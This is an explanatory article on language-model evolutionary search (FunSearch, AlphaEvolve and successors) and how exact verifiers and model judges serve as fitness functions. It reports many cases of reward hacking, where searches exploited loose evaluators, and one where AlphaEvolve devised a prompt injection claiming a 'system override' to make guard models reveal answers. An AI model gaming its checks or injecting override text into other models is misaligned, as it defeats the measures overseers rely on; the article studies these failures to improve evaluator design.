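# Exact verifiers and model judges as fitness functions in evolutionary search by language models

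## How language models run an evolutionary search

Evolutionary search with language models is a way to find programs, mathematical constructions and, more recently, research ideas. A language model writes variations on a starting solution, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the model then writes further variations on the better ones. Google DeepMind established the method with FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) described its larger successor in *AlphaEvolve*. Both systems found mathematical constructions better than the best on record, and both used code to score solutions.

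This approach suits problems where a program can compute success, but in most research a program can't. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, point out that nobody knows whether an idea is true until someone tests it, and that how surprising it is depends on what the field already believes. Builders of idea-generating systems therefore often use another model's ratings of novelty and quality instead. Does the same search still select for merit when it runs on these ratings, or does it select for whatever the rater happens to score highly?

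### The loop

The method grew out of hill climbing. To find a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible and no triangles or four-cycles, a programmer can start from a random graph, add or delete an edge, and keep the change if the score goes up. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain how FunSearch differs. FunSearch searches among programs that generate graphs, and a language model makes the changes. Elegant mathematical objects often have short programs, so a search through programs tends to avoid the many messy graphs that are not optimal but are hard to improve by changing one edge.

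An evolutionary search keeps a population of programs rather than only the current best. An archive stores each program with its score. A selection rule picks a few programs, favouring those with high scores, and the language model receives them in a prompt and writes a new one. The evaluator runs the new program and returns a number, called its fitness. If the program crashes, runs out of time or produces something invalid, the system discards it. Otherwise, it joins the archive and may be selected as a parent for later programs. Anything that goes through this process is usually called a candidate, whether it is a program, a hypothesis or an entire paper.

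FunSearch puts two earlier programs into each prompt, sorted from worse to better and numbered as successive versions of one function, and asks the model to write the next version. It also splits the archive into islands that evolve separately. It periodically clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a copy of one of the best programs on the surviving ones, so that a single early success does not crowd out everything else. AlphaEvolve works on whole code files instead of one function, asks the model for edits, and shows it past scores and other feedback. It needs thousands of model outputs, while FunSearch needed around a million.

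The language model generates program variants that usually make sense as code. In the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the FunSearch team replaced the model with hand-designed random mutations and used them to generate more than 50 million programs for one combinatorial problem. The results levelled off well short of the language model's, though they were better than the team had expected.

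### One candidate through one round

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its system with the toy task of placing 15 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

Suppose the archive holds a program that divides a square of side 1 into a four-by-four grid and puts a circle of radius 0.125 in 15 of the 16 cells. Its fitness is the sum of the radii, 15 × 0.125 = 1.875. The selection rule draws this program as a parent, and its code and score go into a prompt with a request for an improvement. The model replies with an edit that uses the empty cell. The quarter of the square around that cell holds three circles but has room for four, so the new code spreads the three out and increases their radii to about 0.127. The evaluator runs the edited program to get the 15 centres and radii, checks that every circle lies inside the square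 and that no two overlap, and returns the new sum, about 1.8815. The child enters the archive with this score. Because the score is higher than the parent's, the selection rule will now tend to favour the child.

In the same round, another edit might raise every radius to 0.13. The radii then add up to 1.95, but neighbouring circles overlap and the outer ones stick out of the square, so the evaluator rejects the candidate. If the evaluator lacked its checks for overlap and for circles outside the square, this invalid packing would become the best candidate in the archive, and its offspring would score even higher with a radius of 0.2.

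In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four open frameworks that work like AlphaEvolve. Most of the rounds in a run went into branches that contributed nothing to the final winner. The chain of parents from the winner back to the starting program had a median length of six on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming-contest tasks. With so few steps, the word "evolution" slightly overstates the process, and a good deal of what these systems achieve probably comes from drawing many candidates and having a reliable way to tell which are good.

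### Why so much depends on the evaluator

Designers can swap any part of the loop except the evaluator and still have a search. Farahbakhsh and colleagues replace even the selection rule with a coding agent, which queries the archive and decides what to build on next. They run the evaluator in a separate container that the agent cannot reach.

The prompt also describes the goal in words, and Georgiev and colleagues found that expert advice in the prompt greatly improved results. But the search selects candidates by their scores, regardless of what is in the prompt. Novikov and colleagues divide the work between a human who defines "What?" and a system that figures out "How?". The human supplies most of the "what" as a function that maps each solution to one or more numbers. Selection cannot account for an aim that is missing from that function.

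Writing a good scoring function takes some craft even in mathematics. On a problem about arranging cylinders so that each touches all the others, Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than counting the cylinders that touch, presumably because it also rewards bringing two cylinders closer together. On other problems, the search drifted towards trivial solutions until they designed a verifier that ruled these out. They say that preparing a problem usually takes a few hours at most. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would guide the system to valid solutions. The two accounts probably measure different things, since setting up a run is quick but finding a score whose maximum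 is something the expert actually wants can be slow. Experts often learn what the score was missing only by looking at the highest-scoring solutions.

### Three kinds of scoring

An exact verifier is an evaluator that computes the stated property of every candidate mechanically, without opinion or sampling error. FunSearch's evaluator for cap sets is an example. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3. The evaluator is a few lines of code that check whether the candidate is a cap set and, if it is, return its size as the score. If it isn't, they return nothing. A mathematician can rerun the check without trusting the model that proposed the candidate.

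Judged fitness is a score that a language model, called a model judge, gives a candidate for a property such as novelty, quality or publishability. Yang and Shi deliberately built a search that used it. An optimizer repeatedly rewrote a harness, meaning the prompts and steps through which a model produces hypotheses. The fitness of each version was the rating that Claude Opus gave its hypotheses for novelty and quality, each on a scale from 1 to 10. In parallel runs, the same optimizer instead tried to increase the number of true hypotheses. Yang and Shi could count these because every hypothesis concerned a machine-learning benchmark whose results were all already in a table. Researchers would use a judge because ordinary research has no such table.

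Much of science falls between these two, in partially verifiable tasks where code can check only some of the claims that matter. Novikov and colleagues show AlphaEvolve editing a program that trains an image classifier. A test set can measure how many images the classifier gets right, but not whether the new design is simple or whether the idea is new and would interest anyone else. AlphaEvolve can use separate calls to a language model to grade a property like simplicity, then add the grade to the other scores or discard candidates that fail on it. The best-known code-scored system therefore offered model grading from the start, as a supplement to its main scoring function.

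### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

An exploit is a feature that raises a candidate's score without the merit the score was meant to measure, and researchers call the outcome reward hacking. The overlapping circles were an invented example. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report a real one from a benchmark for cleaning up noisy signals, where a candidate returned two samples instead of a whole signal and scored 0.9259, while the correct clean signal scores 0.727. The evaluator did not check the length of the output. Selection favours a high score whether the model wrote the trick knowingly or by accident.

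Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. It applies even when a program contains no exploit. The kind of programming contest that Pelleriti and colleagues studied has public tests, which the search can use, and private tests, which decide the ranking. On one contest problem, a framework called ShinkaEvolve raised its public score while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. Another framework, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606 points on the private tests for the same problem. ShinkaEvolve's program may have contained no exploit and simply fitted the public tests too closely, which only a held-out check, a test on data the search never saw, could reveal.

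### Best-of-n selection, evolution and reinforcement learning

Experiments on this subject use three procedures. The simplest, best-of-n selection, generates several finished outputs, scores them all, keeps the top ones and stops. The scores don't influence what the model writes. Yang and Shi tested a similar step, in which a model drafts 30 hypotheses and then selects 10 of them in a second call.

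An evolutionary search puts its best candidates back into the model's prompt. FunSearch keeps the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, frozen, so earlier results are stored in an archive and reach the model only through the prompt. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* compares this method with best-of-n, which generates all its programs from the starting prompt and then picks the best. Both were tested on a hard combinatorial problem, finding large admissible sets, which mathematicians use to build large cap sets. The full system found a set of the maximum size in two of five runs, and best-of-n never did. Five runs are few, but the full system also found larger sets on average.

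Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Two recent systems, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, train the model this way during the search, on the same problem the search is meant to solve.

An exploit that appears in one of every ten thousand outputs will almost never appear in a best-of-16 draw. In an evolutionary run, a single appearance can be enough for it to spread, because its high score carries it into later prompts. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce the exploit even when it isn't in the prompt, and the model may keep doing so on other tasks after the search ends. A judge that works in a best-of-n experiment may therefore still fail as the fitness function of an evolutionary search. Similarly, a collapse under reinforcement learning suggests that evolution with frozen weights could also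 collapse, but doesn't prove that it will.

### Two answers that are too easy

Like model judges, exact checks can be gamed, because code can compute a property perfectly and still compute the wrong one, as the two-sample signal shows. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit evaluators that tested a condition such as positivity only at a discrete set of points when it had to hold everywhere. They also list unreliable calls to cheap language models among the loopholes the search found.

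Model judges seem to provide some useful information. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort code edits into nine types, and on a sample of 200 edits its full set of labels matched a blind human annotator's in 74.5% of cases. Sorting edits is easier than judging novelty, so Yang and Shi's result is more relevant. When Claude Sonnet chose 10 hypotheses from 30 it had written, the share of true ones was .83, compared with .79 when it wrote only ten. Its choices also did better than a random draw from the same pools. This is modest evidence, because the gain came from one model on one benchmark and rests largely on about ten recurring hypotheses.

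Neither of these uses relied heavily on the model's judgment. The edit labels did not affect which programs survived, and the choice of 10 out of 30 happened only once, so no later round could build on its mistakes. When Yang and Shi used a judge's rating as the fitness function of a search, the ratings rose but the share of true hypotheses fell.

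## What an exact verifier establishes and what it leaves open

In a search for cap sets, the fitness is the size of a set that code has checked, so a higher score always means a larger cap set. The search therefore can't go wrong in the way that Yang and Shi's judged search did. But the guarantee covers only the property the code checks. Anything else a mathematician wants, such as a proof that no larger set exists, has to come from other work.

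### Checking a cap set and finding one

A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line. Among the nine vectors of length two with entries 0, 1 and 2, three different vectors lie on a line exactly when they add up to zero modulo 3. The vectors (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set because no three of them add up to zero modulo 3. Adding (2,2) would break this, since (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is zero modulo 3.

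Code can check a bigger set pair by pair. For any two vectors, exactly one third vector completes a line, so the program computes that vector and looks for it in the set. A set of 512 vectors has 130,816 pairs, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. Finding such a set is much harder. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the search space for vectors of length eight at around 3^1600, far too large for brute force.

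FunSearch evolved only a short function that gave each vector a priority. A fixed program around it sorted the vectors by priority and added them one at a time, skipping any that would complete a line. The language model could therefore influence how large the set became, but not whether it was valid. The search started from a function that gave every vector the same priority. The team reported in *Nature* that the search matched the best known sizes in dimensions 3 to 7 and found a cap set of 512 vectors in dimension 8, where the record had been 496.

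Mathematicians also want to know how fast cap sets grow with the dimension. If c(n) is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n, the capacity is the smallest number that c(n)^(1/n) never exceeds. Any cap set gives a lower bound on the capacity. The new cap set gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is weaker than the known bound of 2.2180. To improve on that bound, the team searched for admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. An existing theorem converts each admissible set into a bound on the capacity, so a finite check on one object supports a statement about arbitrarily high dimensions.

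The first admissible set raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program and noticed a symmetry in how it treated the coordinates. They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry and found a set of 237,984 vectors, which raised the bound to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, although the best upper bound is still 2.756.

This kind of search needs more than an exact check. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also want the score to show how much better one candidate is than another, so they place theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope. A program can check a formal proof perfectly, but if it returns only "valid" or "invalid", the search cannot rank one failed attempt above another.

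### AlphaEvolve's records

For most mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for an object, whereas a FunSearch program builds the object directly. Each program gets the best construction so far and a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, and its fitness is the quality of the best construction it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore produce a program that quickly searches millions of possibilities. The winning programs early in a run tend to make large improvements to rough constructions, while later winners refine constructions that are already good. Two Gemini models, one faster and one more capable, write the code. Evaluation can proceed in stages, so that quick tests eliminate weak candidates before longer tests run.

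The best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, using complex numbers. The evolved program searches for coefficients by numerical optimization, which can easily produce values like 0.4999 and a product that is only almost right. The evaluator therefore rounds each coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer. The rounded method must then satisfy 4,096 equations, and if they all hold, it is correct for every pair of matrices.

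Even here, whether the result is a record depends on how the property is stated. An earlier AI system had already found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications also existed for ordinary numbers, but they could not be applied recursively to larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues claim the first improvement in 56 years for methods that avoid both restrictions. The count also excludes additions and the time spent moving data, so an engineer can't tell from it whether the method would run faster.

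AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 other mathematical problems, where it matched the best known construction on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Some of the gains were tiny. For example, the bound in a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record for the "kissing number".

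Georgiev and colleagues then studied a broader set of 67 problems, some of them already solved. They give no tally like the white paper's, but report that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. They set out to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly, so the failures are probably better documented than usual for this kind of work.

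They think AlphaEvolve suits problems with a smooth score that a search can climb, especially when a user can run it on many related problems at once. It did best on constructions within reach of current mathematics that nobody had had time to find, because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so long. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. They also concede that experts could have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods. They stress the advantage of scale, since one system can work through a large class of problems with little setup for each.

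Researchers have continued to improve these records. Georgiev and colleagues mention that others had already improved on some of the constructions in the original white paper. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) extends the method to another classic problem, filling a grid with as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. Farahbakhsh and colleagues claim a new best bound for the first autocorrelation inequality, one of the problems on which AlphaEvolve had set a record. In each case a program can check the construction, so other researchers need not trust the system that found it.

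### From a checked pattern to a proof

Checking one object is easier than showing that a recipe works in infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues faced this difficulty with Kakeya sets over finite fields. For a prime p, the space consists of all points whose coordinates are integers modulo p. A Kakeya set contains a full line in every direction, and the problem is to build one with as few points as possible.

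AlphaEvolve searched for a program that would produce a Kakeya set for any prime p. The evaluator ran each candidate on many large primes and averaged the sizes of the sets, scaled to make them comparable. In three dimensions, one of the constructions it found has at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points when p leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this bound is 53 of the 125 points in the space.

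At this stage the evidence was a pattern that held for every prime the evaluator had tried. The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, and asked it for an explicit formula for the size of the set. If it could derive one, they compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. Agreement made them more confident in Deep Think's proof, but a wrong proof can still end in a correct formula. In one three-dimensional case they went further and had AlphaProof, another Google system, turn the argument into a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result then held for all the primes in question, including the ones nobody had tested. (Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.)

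This last step worked because the proof was long but fairly elementary, and Lean's library already contained everything it needed. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves. The size of the set no longer had an exact formula, only an estimate with an error term, so the researchers couldn't compare it with the sizes they had computed. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof. AlphaEvolve and Deep Think were still producing constructions and proofs, but without a mechanical check, the researchers checked the proofs by hand in both four and five dimensions.

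The improvements were modest. In each of the three dimensions, the new constructions match the leading terms of the best earlier bound and improve only the lower-order terms, which had not been the focus of the earlier work. Outside a three-dimensional subspace, the four-dimensional construction is the same as the published one up to a trivial change of variables, although nobody had explicitly given AlphaEvolve the paper containing it.

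### What a record leaves open

A construction proves that something is possible, but showing that nothing better is possible takes a separate argument. For p = 5 in three dimensions, the general lower bound that Georgiev and colleagues quote works out to 39 points, so these two bounds place the size of the smallest Kakeya set between 39 and 53. The first autocorrelation inequality also has a gap between its bounds. It concerns how low the peak can be when one combines a function with itself in a certain way, and each function that a search finds gives an upper bound on the constant. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound from 1.5098 to 1.5053, while the best lower bound was 1.28, and nobody knows which bound is closer to the true value. Even for multiplying 3 × 3 matrices, mathematicians don't know whether the best known count of 23 multiplications is the minimum.

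A score also covers only the inputs on which the evaluator ran the program. FunSearch evolved rules for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few bins as possible when they arrive one at a time. Code can count the bins exactly for any list of items. The researchers then tested the evolved rule on four standard datasets that were not used in training, three of which had larger instances than the training lists. On the largest, the rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for a common rule called best fit. This is good statistical evidence that the rule generalizes to similar lists, but it could still perform poorly on an unusual sequence of items.

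Novikov and colleagues dealt with the same issue when AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for a component of language models and made it 32% faster. During the search, the evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs. Experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The random tests were quick enough to run on every candidate, and the experts only had to check once.

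People had mostly decided beforehand which results would be interesting, so the evaluators did not measure this. Two mathematicians outside Google DeepMind, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve set its first records, and advised on how to state them. People also worked on the results after a run. For Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve's first three-dimensional construction used surfaces so complicated that Deep Think could not easily analyse them. The construction was useful mainly as a starting point for the researchers, who simplified it by hand and added probabilistic ideas to get a better one. Their improved construction became the basis of a separate paper by Tao.

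Exact scoring helps establish one kind of novelty. If a construction beats every published one, the model can't have copied it from its training data, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out. This argument requires a reliable record of the best published result, and it applies only to numerical improvements. Even then, a new construction may not contain a new idea.

### How much of the credit belongs to evolution

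The systems that made these discoveries used islands, archives, selection rules and elaborate prompts. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested how much of this machinery was necessary. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. The first, independent sampling, is the same as best-of-n selection. The second, sampling in rounds, also shows the model some of its earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from the same Gemini family.

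| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
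| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the ranking on any single problem could be luck. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is not fair, since its budget was probably much larger and its prompts contained more expert knowledge. Still, ShinkaEvolve, which has dozens of settings, should have done better if its selection rule were responsible for most of the progress.

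The prompt and the statement of the problem made a larger difference. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which includes expert hints about the problem, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the uncertainty inequality, a problem from Fourier analysis, so that the search covered a wider class of functions and the score was easier to optimize. All three methods improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482. This gain, which came after a person changed the evaluator, was about twenty times the 0.0002 by which AlphaEvolve's original record had lowered the bound. Similarly, Georgiev and colleagues found that telling AlphaEvolve that a much smaller Nikodym set was possible in two dimensions was enough for it to find sets of that size.

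Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical searches and adjusted only their numerical settings, using a standard tuning method that called the evaluator 24 times. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. In one Heilbronn run, where the aim is to place points so that they form no small triangles, evolution had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. Much of the later evolution was apparently an inefficient way to adjust numbers.

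The same team tested whether breakthroughs depended on a lucky history. They took 36 points where a run had reached a new best score and, for each, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost never matched the original, but they typically recovered about 76% of its score. The earlier programs in the prompt had therefore helped, though the winning program was partly due to chance.

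Evolution seems to matter most on hard problems that need many successive improvements, and much less where a capable model can write a good optimizer in one attempt. On the kissing number, every method with a $20 budget finished far below AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues note that models tend to write out the vectors for this problem from scratch instead of extending a known arrangement, so the problem should favour methods that improve on earlier work. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without evolution by giving the model the same starting program every time, and the results were clearly worse on both the kissing number and matrix multiplication. FunSearch's comparison on admissible sets also favoured evolution.

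It is less clear that any particular selection strategy is better than the others. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Gupta and colleagues in which none of 30 fixed strategies reliably beat a simple baseline when all had equal budgets. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also report that their own agent-run search matched or beat every baseline that used the same model on eleven standard tasks. *CodeEvolve* reports beating two rival systems on six of nine problems under matched conditions. Both results come from the developers of the winning system and deserve some caution, but they suggest that a better search can still help.

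Researchers have removed the islands, the archive and selection by fitness during the search, often with little loss in performance. But even the simplest baseline in these experiments used the evaluator to choose the final result, so none of the experiments tested what happens without an exact check.

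## How search exploits evaluators written as code

In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the goal is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on a square grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to write a program that solves this for a grid of any size, but they scored the programs only on grids whose side length is a perfect square. The evaluator counted the tiles correctly, and the search found programs that are optimal for all of those grids. When the researchers ran one of these programs on other sizes, it was optimal for only some of them.

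An exact verifier's score captures the aim only if a person translated that aim into code well. Running the code again can't reveal a bad translation, because it returns the same number. Many evaluators written as code aren't exact, because they have to approximate a quantity that a computer can't calculate in full.

### Approximate checks

AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems in the study by Georgiev and colleagues and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The researchers call the loopholes that the search found, such as conditions tested only at certain points, the "cheating phenomenon". If a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at multiples of 0.1, cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

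The evaluator for the first problem the team tried had a similar weakness. The problem concerns how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself, and the evaluator had to estimate integrals of whatever function AlphaEvolve proposed. Numerical integration samples a function at finitely many points and estimates its values in between. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that skewed these estimates in its favor and produced impossibly high scores. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, for which the integrals reduce to finite sums.

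A numerical tolerance created a loophole in the verifier for a problem of Paul Erdős about convex polygons. Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equidistant from it. In *math discovery at scale*, a November 2025 blog post, Terence Tao, a co-author of the study, recalls that the first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal. A polygon can pass such a check if its vertices form three tight clusters of four, one near each corner of a triangle, because each vertex is then almost the same distance from all four vertices in another cluster.

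The version of the evaluator that Georgiev and colleagues describe scales each polygon to a diameter of 1 and divides the error at each vertex by the square of the shortest side. If the shortest side is a millionth, this multiplies the error by a trillion, so clustering the vertices no longer improves the score. With this score, AlphaEvolve found no polygon in which every vertex has four others equidistant from it, whereas the looser verifier would have accepted a false counterexample to an open problem. AlphaEvolve did find polygons with three, which mathematicians already knew to be possible.

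A tolerance does no harm when it is possible to prove that an exact solution exists near the approximate one. For the kissing number, the team could accept arrangements of spheres whose total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, because they could then prove that there was an exact arrangement nearby.

### The right area under the wrong line

In another problem, the evaluator used the wrong formula, though its arithmetic was correct. The problem asks how few triangles a large graph can have if it contains a given share of all possible edges. A graph with half of the possible edges may have no triangles, if its vertices form two equal groups and every edge runs between the groups. With three equal groups, the graph has two thirds of the possible edges, and 2/9 of all triples of vertices form triangles. Mathematicians already know the minimum for every share of edges, so Georgiev and colleagues could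 use the problem as a test.

AlphaEvolve had to find 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph's share of edges against its share of triangles, joined the points with straight lines, and scored the area under them, which the search had to minimize. Every point came from a valid graph, and the code could compute the area correctly. But between some of the points, the true minimum share of triangles lies above the straight line, so no graph exists on that part of the line. Halfway between the two graphs just described, the line gives a triangle share of about 0.111, while the known formula gives a minimum of about 0.119.

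AlphaEvolve placed its points where the straight lines would cut off as much of the curve as possible, and its area came out smaller than the true minimum allows. As the share of edges in a graph rises, the minimum share of triangles can't fall, and it can't rise more than three times as fast. The researchers used this fact to replace the straight lines with ones that always stay on or above the true curve. At the same halfway point, those two graphs now give only an upper limit of 0.222, which the search can lower by supplying more graphs. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct solution.

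### Evolved programs that call a language model

Georgiev and colleagues also let the evolved programs prompt other language models. In one experiment, a program had to identify hidden mathematical functions. It earned 1,000 units for each correct guess, spent 1 unit to evaluate the function at a point, and spent 10 to question an "oracle", a model given the function. The oracle had instructions to answer simple questions but never reveal the whole function. Scoring one program took about a hundred hidden functions and hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the team could afford only very cheap models.

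At first, the programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs phrased their questions so that the oracle sometimes repeated the function in its answer, and the best programs were the ones that got it to do this fastest. The researchers then limited the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the cheap model often answered wrongly, which made the evaluation noisy. The final programs beat programs that had no access to a model, but they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

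A second experiment used a logic puzzle with three doors and three guards. The guards are an angel who always tells the truth, a devil who always lies, and a gatekeeper who is truthful only about the prize behind one of the doors. The prizes are $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes-or-no questions. Cheap language models played the guards, and AlphaEvolve's score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

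Within minutes, the search found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules. It averaged only $83 because the models couldn't reliably answer questions of the form "If I were to ask you whether…, would you say yes?" Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve's notes then included a proposal for a prompt injection, text designed to override a model's instructions. The winning program's prompt combined a supposed critical system override, an instruction for the guard to act as an angel, and a direct question about where the money was. It earned $110 every time.

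The $110 program hadn't solved the puzzle as the $83 program had, because a real devil would lie in answer to the direct question. The code averaged the winnings correctly in both cases, but once a program's logic was perfect, it could score higher only by manipulating the guards better.

### One transaction out of a hundred

A small omission in a check can distort a comparison between search methods. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three evolutionary search strategies, all using GPT-5 mini, on tasks that papers in this field commonly use. They ran each strategy on each task 40 times, with a different seed and 200 rounds in each run. One task was to schedule workloads of 100 database transactions to finish as quickly as possible. The score is 1,000,000 divided by one plus the time the schedule takes.

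The evaluator checks that a program's schedule doesn't list any transaction twice, but it doesn't check that all 100 transactions are there. A schedule containing only transaction 17 therefore passes the check, and it finishes very quickly.

| Strategy | Expected score with one seed | Best score with forty seeds | Makespan of best program | Transactions that the best program scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
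| EvoX | 4,255 | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,229 | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 4,766 | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction in each of three workloads and skipped the other 297. Its makespan of 46 gives a score of 1,000,000/47, or about 21,277, roughly four times any earlier result. OpenEvolve's best program completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third. EvoX ranked last officially, although its best program was the only one of the three programs that scheduled every transaction.

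Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction schedule. A researcher who picked one of these runs at random would have had a 5% chance of seeing it. With three randomly chosen runs the chance would have been about 15%, and with ten, 44%. Because the method keeps the best score over all runs, one appearance is enough to replace every legitimate result. AdaEvolve's score on this task peaked within 40 rounds, so longer runs would have added little. The researchers found the flaw mainly because they started the search many times.

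The exploit also affects AdaEvolve's score with one seed, although that score looks unremarkable. Oved and colleagues average it over all 40 runs, including the two that used the exploit. If both of those scored close to 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which is below both rivals. AdaEvolve's lead with one seed would then come entirely from programs that skipped 99% of the work.

### What a repair costs

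These faults are easier to deal with than many other kinds of error, because someone who understands one can usually reproduce it and fix it in the code. The transaction evaluator, for example, only needs a check that compares each schedule with the full list of transactions. Saved programs don't change, so researchers can also retest them with a better evaluator, as Oved and colleagues did when they counted the transactions each program had scheduled. These are strong reasons to write evaluators as code, but repairs have drawbacks, some of which affect the search itself.

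Stricter checks often run more slowly, which matters when a search has to score thousands of programs. For the uncertainty inequality, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast verifier that used floating-point numbers, and could accept slightly wrong answers, with a more reliable one that used exact fractions. For a problem about polynomials, they saved time by testing values at a limited number of points during the run and at more points afterwards. The later check protects the final result, but it can't recover the time the search spent improving a bad candidate.

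Some repairs exclude genuine solutions. In a problem about how often a set of points can lie on a set of lines, rounding errors make it hard to tell whether a point is exactly on a line or just very close to it. Georgiev and colleagues avoided these errors by allowing only points with integer coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. Code can then decide every case exactly, but some arrangements of points and lines can't exist under these restrictions, so the search could never find them.

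Designers also have to choose whether to reject an invalid candidate outright or penalize it. A penalty can reflect how close a candidate is to being valid, which helps the search improve it. But if breaking a rule adds 10 points and the penalty subtracts only 5, the search will favor candidates that break the rule. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's users, recommends raising the penalty substantially and, if that fails, stating in the prompt that solutions which break the rule are invalid. It warns of a similar problem when a score adds up several goals, since the search may improve one and neglect the rest. Users may need two or three trial runs to find suitable weights for the goals. In their packing problems, Georgiev and colleagues chose the penalty so that even a locally optimal arrangement couldn't contain overlapping shapes.

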